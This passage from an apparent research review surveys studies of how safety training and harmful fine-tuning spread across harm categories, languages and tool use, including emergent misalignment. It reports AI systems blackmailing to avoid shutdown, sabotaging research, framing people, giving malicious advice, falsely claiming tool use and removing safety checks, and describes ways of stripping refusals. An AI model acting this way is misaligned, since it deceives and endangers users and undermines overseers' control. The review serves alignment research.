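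This is also the main weakness of the experiment as evidence for a shared harm component. A model that is already close to refusing most harmful requests may need only a slight push, which needn't have anything to do with harm. The sharp rise in refusals of safe XSTest prompts fits either explanation, since those prompts contain alarming words. Refusals of maths problems would be more informative, because a shared harm component shouldn't cause the model to refuse those.

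In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction about broad training sets, though they didn't deliberately leave out any category. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. They picked the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or in equal numbers from each category using only refusals of harmful requests. A scoring model then rated how harmful the replies to 700 harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 4. With no safety examples, the average was 2.37.

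| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In experiments by Pham and colleagues, the number of training examples affected protection against new harmful requests far more than balancing the categories did. Balancing helped a little with 150 examples and made no difference with 500. Choosing clear refusals helped about as much as balancing. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that covering many categories is crucial.

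A random sample of 150 examples probably includes most of the common categories, so the comparison is mostly between even and uneven coverage. The small difference is still what we'd expect if most of each example's benefit came from something the categories share. If each category needed its own examples, uneven coverage should have left obvious gaps in what the model refuses.

A cleaner experiment would train a base model to refuse requests from 10 of CatQA's 11 categories and test it on the remaining one, leaving out each category in turn. The training set would need matched harmless requests, because Xue and colleagues showed that a model can otherwise learn to refuse almost everything. Researchers could then check whether refusal spreads more to an untrained category when its direction has a higher cosine similarity to the directions of the trained categories.

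Experiments on this spread should measure how probable a refusal is, not just whether one occurs. For example, Joad and colleagues' refusal directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincide, so the simple model predicts almost complete spread between them. If both categories ended up well past the refusal threshold, counting refusals would not reveal a small shortfall.

### From one language to others

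Multilingual training allows a more controlled test, because researchers can keep the harm categories fixed and change only the language. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) wrote harmful requests in 14 categories and 12 European languages. They trained abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on pairs of replies, where each pair contained a preferred refusal and a harmful reply.

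Training on 2,889 English pairs alone greatly reduced harmful answers in every language. Across all 12 languages, the rate fell from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8B model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70B model. However, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak.

Training on all 12 languages lowered the 70B model's average to 0.5%, but it used 12 times as many examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The 8B model did slightly worse with the larger set (3.5%) than with English alone.

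The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. These are some of the rates of harmful answers:

| Training language | English | Spanish | Polish | Slovak | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% |
| English | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 12.4% | 9.0% | 25.3% | 25.8% |
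| Polish | 12.0% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 8.5% | 19.6% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 18.4% | 8.1% |

Refusal training in English protects Latvian much better than refusal training in Latvian protects English. Krasnodębska and colleagues say that safety transfers better between related languages, and Spanish and Portuguese do protect each other well. But relatedness can't be the main factor, because 12.4% of answers in Spanish were still harmful after training in Italian, compared with 0.4% after training in English. How well the model knows the training language seems to matter more. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in languages with little available text score lower on the harmfulness direction, which would give training in such a language a weaker signal to link to refusal.

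These results fit a harm signal shared across languages. Abliteration removes refusal but barely affects recognition of harm, as Llorente-Saguer found in smaller models. A few thousand English examples may therefore only have had to reconnect recognition to refusal, which would also explain why training was so efficient. The experiment is thus better evidence about restoring refusals than about teaching them to a model that never had any.

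English-only training also made the 8B model reply in English to users writing in other languages. The share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Because every training example ended in a refusal, part of the drop in harmful answers could come from a general tendency to refuse. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, but the test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse a harmless Slovak question about killing weeds.

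### From refusing in words to refusing to act

A model with tools can do harm before it writes any answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied the simplest version of this problem by giving seven open-weight models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page, and the researchers recorded whether the model called the tool. Fetching a page is harmless in itself, but when the models fetched one after a harmful request, their replies were harmful 74.5% of the time on average.

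The model followed 33.6% of its harmful calls with a written refusal in the same turn, so someone who read only the text would have thought it had declined.

Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. The training contained no tools, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test. Three models made fewer harmful calls afterwards and still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers steered the untrained models along a direction for written refusal and subtracted the effect of a random direction:

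| Model | Harmful calls before training | Change after refusal training | Change when steered towards written refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | −19.6 points | −5.8 points |
| Hermes-3 8B | 84.5% | −54.8 points | −33.3 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | −61.5 points | −71.4 points |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. This suggests that training on written refusals carries over to tool use to the extent that the decision to call a tool already depends on the model's refusal direction. Three models are too few to establish that, and the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each. The connection can also be reversed, since steering Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal increased its harmful calls by 11.9 points.

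The training gave no clear result in the other four models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, Llama-3.2-3B used it less, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run might have given different results. The test shows that training on 80 written refusals can affect a new kind of decision, but it doesn't show that the effect spreads to new harm categories, because the researchers held out individual requests rather than whole categories.

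Whether a model calls a tool seems to depend more on what the user wants to do than on the topic. The researchers split 147 requests into a topic (such as a controlled drug), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a detail (such as "step by step"), then replaced each part with something neutral or removed it. Making the operation neutral changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. When the pages stayed the same but the goal was protective or educational, six of the seven models called the tool almost every time. If the models grouped requests by topic alone, they should have called it less often.

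However, replacing "produce" with a neutral word also changes how natural and useful a request is, so the 19 points don't measure harmfulness alone.

Changing the language widens the gap. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) repeated the test with ten models, including commercial ones from 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Translating the harmful requests into six other languages raised the average rate of tool calls from 46.9% to 67.4%. In the four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95%. A general increase in tool use wouldn't explain this difference, because the models had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

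The same experiments show that researchers can easily mistake incompetence for safety. When four of the smaller models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the audited harmless replies were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model said it had trouble with the language or failed to produce a usable answer. If a model gives more harmless replies after refusal training in a new language, part of the increase could therefore come from failures to answer rather than refusals.

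In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the most likely cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Wei and colleagues had predicted something close to this three years earlier.

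In one attempt to fill the gap, the team took existing training chats with harmful requests, left the user's message unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. They also made the developer's instructions at the start of the chat longer and more varied. Behaviour in the fictional scenarios then improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. Because they made both changes together, it isn't clear how much the tools contributed, but making chats look more like agent tasks apparently helped even though the model never had to act.

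### Training on examples and training on reasons

All of this training uses examples that pair a harmful request with a good response. A developer can also teach the model the reasons for the response, hoping it will apply them to requests the examples don't cover.

OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in late 2024. Researchers show a model the written safety rules and have it reason about a request before answering. A second model, which also sees the rules, selects the best results. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the first model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it has to recall the rules. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the rules. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models and reported that these models resisted more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and generalised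 better to situations outside their training.

To recall a rule, a model must still notice that it applies, and o3, one of these models, apparently failed to do this with the firework question in the first section. OpenAI also organises its rules by harm category, so this kind of training may make a model's categories matter more than training on refusal examples does. A model that puts a request in the wrong category could apply the wrong rule, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

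Kutasov and colleagues compared examples and reasons more directly. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it on several kinds of data, measured in tokens:

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
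| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical discussion | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The first result is surprising because the training examples closely resembled the test and all showed good behaviour. Adding the reasoning made them several times as effective. The advice examples worked as well as the best of the others with a small fraction of the data, even though the dilemma was a person's and the model only gave advice.

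The difference was larger on Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't improve audit scores, even with 85 million tokens, while the model trained on advice scored best. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because the problem remains but the test no longer detects it.

In the final step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, barely better than before training. So something in the content of the answers carried over, not just the practice of giving advice. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the ethical reasoning, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, and they didn't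 separate the two effects.

These experiments concern the model's own conduct, while most refusals concern a user's plans. A shared harm component could link the two kinds of behavior if the model represents blackmail the same way whether a user proposes it or the model considers it. But the study did not measure activations, and a change in the model's general character would explain the results equally well.

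In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the rules they were supposed to follow, before any chat training. They then trained the models on identical examples. Models whose documents described different rules ended up with different values. The same examples can therefore generalize differently depending on what the model has already learned about the principles they illustrate, which we wouldn't expect from a fixed harm direction.

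Kutasov and colleagues got a related result by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

An early OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found no such benefit. Researchers trained versions of a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. The two versions scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests, and the effects on tests close to the documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The documents and the later training differed from Anthropic's, and the content of the documents may explain the different results. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in detail and gave the reasons for its choices.

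Success at Anthropic has also been uneven. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement comes from someone who studies the company's models, and it matters more because it came seven months after the more hopeful *Teaching Claude Why*. In that work, the advice, documents and stories all improved behaviour well outside the situations they covered, and only the training on test-like dilemmas failed to carry over to the audit. The two views can both be right if training generalises widely only when developers choose the data well.

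Kutasov and colleagues had also found that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The harm was the same in each version, so the effect of the model's earlier safety training depended partly on the character and not only on the kind of wrongdoing.

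## How training on one kind of wrongdoing spreads to others

Bad behaviour can spread beyond its training examples in two ways. A model trained on harmful answers may stop refusing harmful requests, including kinds its training never covered. It may also misbehave when asked for nothing harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Similar narrow training can cause both, but they seem to depend on different parts of the model.

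### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

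Control experiments narrow down the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned. So did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which suggests that losing refusals is a separate problem.

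Training on data other than code can have the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

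A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the misalignment can't come only from undoing that training. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it misaligned. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but with code it didn't appear until 75% was insecure.

Cheating spread less widely. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they more often claimed to have used tools they didn't have and more often removed safety checks in test scenarios.

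### How far the effect reaches

Researchers usually have a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. Wang and colleagues had also seen this. Their code-trained models more often mentioned a desire for control, while their advice-trained models more often gave users harmful advice.

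Misalignment also spreads to some prompts more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

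The −0.73 correlation probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. In the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave. But the correlation also held for insecure code, where the closer prompts weren't more open-ended. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before the training could predict alignment scores after it.

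The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues kept the content of datasets but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

Recovery may be less impressive than it first looked. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in their insecure-code model by training it on 120 secure-code examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in its own models, but attributes most of it to a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

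### Features for characters

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much more active they became in misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

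Steering misaligned models away from these features reduced their misalignment. This is better evidence than the first result, because the team had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment in the original model.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

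Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm or related styles, such as understatement and scathing reviews, none of which is a kind of harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. This would also strengthen those characters' other habits.

The sarcasm may partly come from the training data. The team ranked the features using models trained on obviously wrong answers, which were often cartoonish. Models trained on subtly wrong answers had less activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and more in the one for understatement.

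Harmful training may weaken a model's usual assistant character as well as strengthen a worse one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most during harmful training, and found that turning several of them back up realigned the misaligned models. However, many of these features did little to misalign the original model when turned down.

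### A direction that some models share

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked instead for a single direction, by subtracting a misaligned model's mean activations on its aligned answers from those on its misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from models trained on other data made them more aligned. The directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another.

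Two later studies found shared parts as well. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head moved activations along that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas random lists of five would almost never share even one. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads lowered misalignment:

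| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts. The same heads might also matter after harmless training, but Haseeb and Tahir did not rank the heads of a harmlessly trained copy of the model to check.

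Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified weights behind the misalignment caused by training on one set of bad advice, and set those weights to zero in the original model. Training the edited model on a different set of bad advice usually caused less misalignment, although the model still learned the bad advice.

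Both studies used the same three kinds of data, all in the form of advice. When Li and colleagues compared more varied datasets, the shared direction mostly disappeared:

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
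| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice had more in common with the direction for unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, than with the direction for the same medical advice written as code. The directions therefore seem to reflect the format of the training data more than the kind of wrongdoing. The code-format models misbehaved less, so their directions may be noisier. But noise alone doesn't easily explain why ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

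### Removing refusals in one category

The other kind of spread is easier to compare with harm categories. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one category, then measured refusals in seven. They did this by making the model's own refusals less probable, without showing it any harmful answers. One category was cybersecurity. The other, which they call safety, drew on several general collections of harmful requests. These are the refusal rates:

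| Requests | Mistral before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Qwen before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71.0% |
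| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 42.0% | 44.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 47.0% | 10.5% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals mostly affected cybersecurity, with some spread to safety, while removing safety refusals weakened refusals in nearly every category. Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but what spread was a loss of refusals. They did not test whether the models became malicious towards ordinary users.

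They then asked whether refusals had spread between categories with similar activations. At layer 5 of Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to activations for safety requests, while the safety direction was similar to activations for all the categories. That matches the pattern in the table, but with only two trained categories, many other explanations would too. The directions may also reflect topic or phrasing, because they capture how requests within a category vary, without comparing those requests with harmless twins.

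The breadth of the safety set may be enough to explain the result. In the previous section's simple model, training on many categories changes what those categories share, which affects every category. Qwen also refused far fewer safe XSTest prompts afterwards, so its tendency to refuse had weakened for both harmful and safe requests.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found a similar result when training on harmful answers. Its researchers trained a code-writing Qwen model on 300 examples from each of three collections, two about cybersecurity and one general. The general collection weakened refusals of harmful coding requests the most, raising compliance to between 92% and 98% on three benchmarks. If only closeness mattered, the cybersecurity examples should have weakened them more. The collections may also have differed in how fully their answers complied, which could explain the result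 without categories.

Orgad and colleagues tested the spread between narrower categories. They found the weights that most helped a model write harmful answers of one kind, such as malware, and set them to zero. This greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, even under jailbreaks that prevented refusal. They excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the category being tested, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. In their main experiments, they needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

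So models also produce different kinds of harmful answers partly through a shared component. Conversely, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that editing a model to refuse one category of request also raised refusals in neighbouring categories.

We don't yet know whether spillover is larger between categories whose harmfulness directions are closer. Finding out would require removing refusals in ten or more categories, one at a time, and comparing the spillover with the cosines between the categories' directions.

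### What fine-tuning does to the harm and refusal signals

Models mostly still recognize harm after harmful training, as earlier sections described, but that recognition changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a probe on each of six safety-trained models, then applied it without retraining after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had almost eliminated refusals. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.995. But with their original thresholds, their accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests.

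Both results are possible because the scores shifted. As in the earlier Swahili example, harmful prompts can score higher than harmless ones and still fall below the threshold. If a model's refusals depend on a similar threshold, the shift could explain why it stops refusing while a retrained probe still works perfectly.

To find where refusal was failing, Lee and colleagues replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the original model. Refusals returned quite suddenly once the replaced layer was deep enough, around layer 15 of 32 in one set of Llama-3.1-8B runs. They then repeated the harmful training with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The model still lost its refusals, but now the replacement restored them only at layer 27 or 28. Harmful training can therefore break the link between recognition and refusal in more than one place.

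Freezing did help when there were only a few harmful examples. Even with 100 examples, a safety classifier rated fewer of the answers unsafe, although the models rarely refused outright. Many of the answers rated safe contained legal or ethical warnings.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the refusal directions themselves as Llama-3.1-8B learned from ten harmful examples. They compared the original refusal directions, $B_0$, with those they recomputed after training, $B_t$:

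$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions, and the norm adds up the cosines between the best-matching pairs. With one direction, a 60-degree turn gives a drift of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Drift rose throughout training, and activations for harmful prompts moved away from the original directions. Compliance with harmful requests rose at the same time.

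Asif and Amiri then added a penalty for changing activations along the original refusal directions, while leaving the model free to learn in other directions. After fine-tuning with this penalty, their models resisted attacks about as well as the original models. This is consistent with the failure of freezing, which protects some layers but lets the model change freely in the rest. The penalty instead protects certain directions at the layers where training makes its changes.

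Even harmless training can weaken refusal slightly. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured 24 traits. Whichever trait they trained, the model tended to drift towards its base version, becoming less caring towards users and refusing fewer harmful requests. Neutral training data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Some of the spread after harmful training may therefore not be caused by the harm in the examples.

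A model can also begin to refuse a request and then give harmful content, so its first words can be a poor guide to whether it will refuse. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a model had an initial refusal probability of 0.6 to 0.9 on 68 harmful requests after cybersecurity training, but it gave harmful content in response to 52 of them.

### One kind of wrong or one kind of character

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model represents different wrongs as the same kind of thing, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the others. The other is that the model infers what sort of character would produce its training examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes predicting the effects of training by asking what sort of person would be good at the task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

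The two accounts often agree, since a character who gives dangerous medical advice might well rob banks. They differ on cases like these:

| Training | If wrongs are one kind | If the model infers a character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | no misalignment, because nothing is wrong | some, if unpleasant characters have such tastes | misalignment |
| Bad behaviour that the prompt asks for | misalignment | less, because the request explains the behaviour | less misalignment |
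| Cooperative behaviour | no increase in harm | a kinder character | more help with harmful requests |

The first result, which Woodruff reported in 2025, is hard to explain with a shared representation of harm. It is even harder to explain that way because Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.80 between models trained on unpopular tastes and models trained on bad medical advice. The unpopular tastes may suggest someone contrary or provocative, but the similarity may also come from the conversational format that both datasets share.

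The second result comes from inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced separately in 2025. They rewrote the prompts in their training data to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, and found less misalignment afterwards. On the character account, this is because following an instruction reveals less about character, even though the behaviour is just as bad. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already makes the behaviour likely, so training doesn't need to change the model as much. The computer security control is weaker evidence for the character account, because a model that represents wrongs as one kind could also treat writing the code for a class as acceptable.

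The third result counts against both accounts. Training on cooperation made all three of Hunter and colleagues' models more willing to help with requests to harm someone. The models also became more punitive, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to go along with the user.

Evidence about model weights favours separate explanations for the two kinds of spread. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment. The removal should have reduced it if misaligned models used the shared component that produces malware or hate speech on request.

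The character account still doesn't explain some findings. When Li and colleagues prompted ordinary models to play a harmful character, the harmfulness of the answers no longer depended on a prompt's distance from the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code answered very differently from models playing toxic characters. Both results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but training could strengthen some of a character's traits in some contexts.

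Hunter and colleagues came closest to comparing the accounts directly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 predict how training on each trait would affect the others, using a different written theory each time. One theory was about characters, and in another, traits spread when their directions are similar. The correlations between predictions and results ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, with no theory clearly ahead. These scores partly reflect how well Claude can apply a theory, but predictions based on correlations between traits in people, which should matter under the character account, did no better, at 0.32. Assuming that every kind of training causes the same drift gave 0.58, and using results from other models gave 0.71. The spread is therefore fairly regular, and neither account explains most of it.

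The character account explains emergent misalignment better so far, mainly because training on harmless tastes can also cause it. A shared tendency to refuse is a simpler explanation for the loss of refusals, which can spread without any sign of a malicious character. Researchers could further distinguish the accounts by training two models on the same wrong medical advice, given by a careless assistant in one dataset and by an assistant who wants to hurt the patient in the other. If only the harm in the advice matters, both models should become equally misaligned. If character matters, the model trained on the careless assistant should make more mistakes in other fields but be no more likely to suggest crimes such as robbing a bank.
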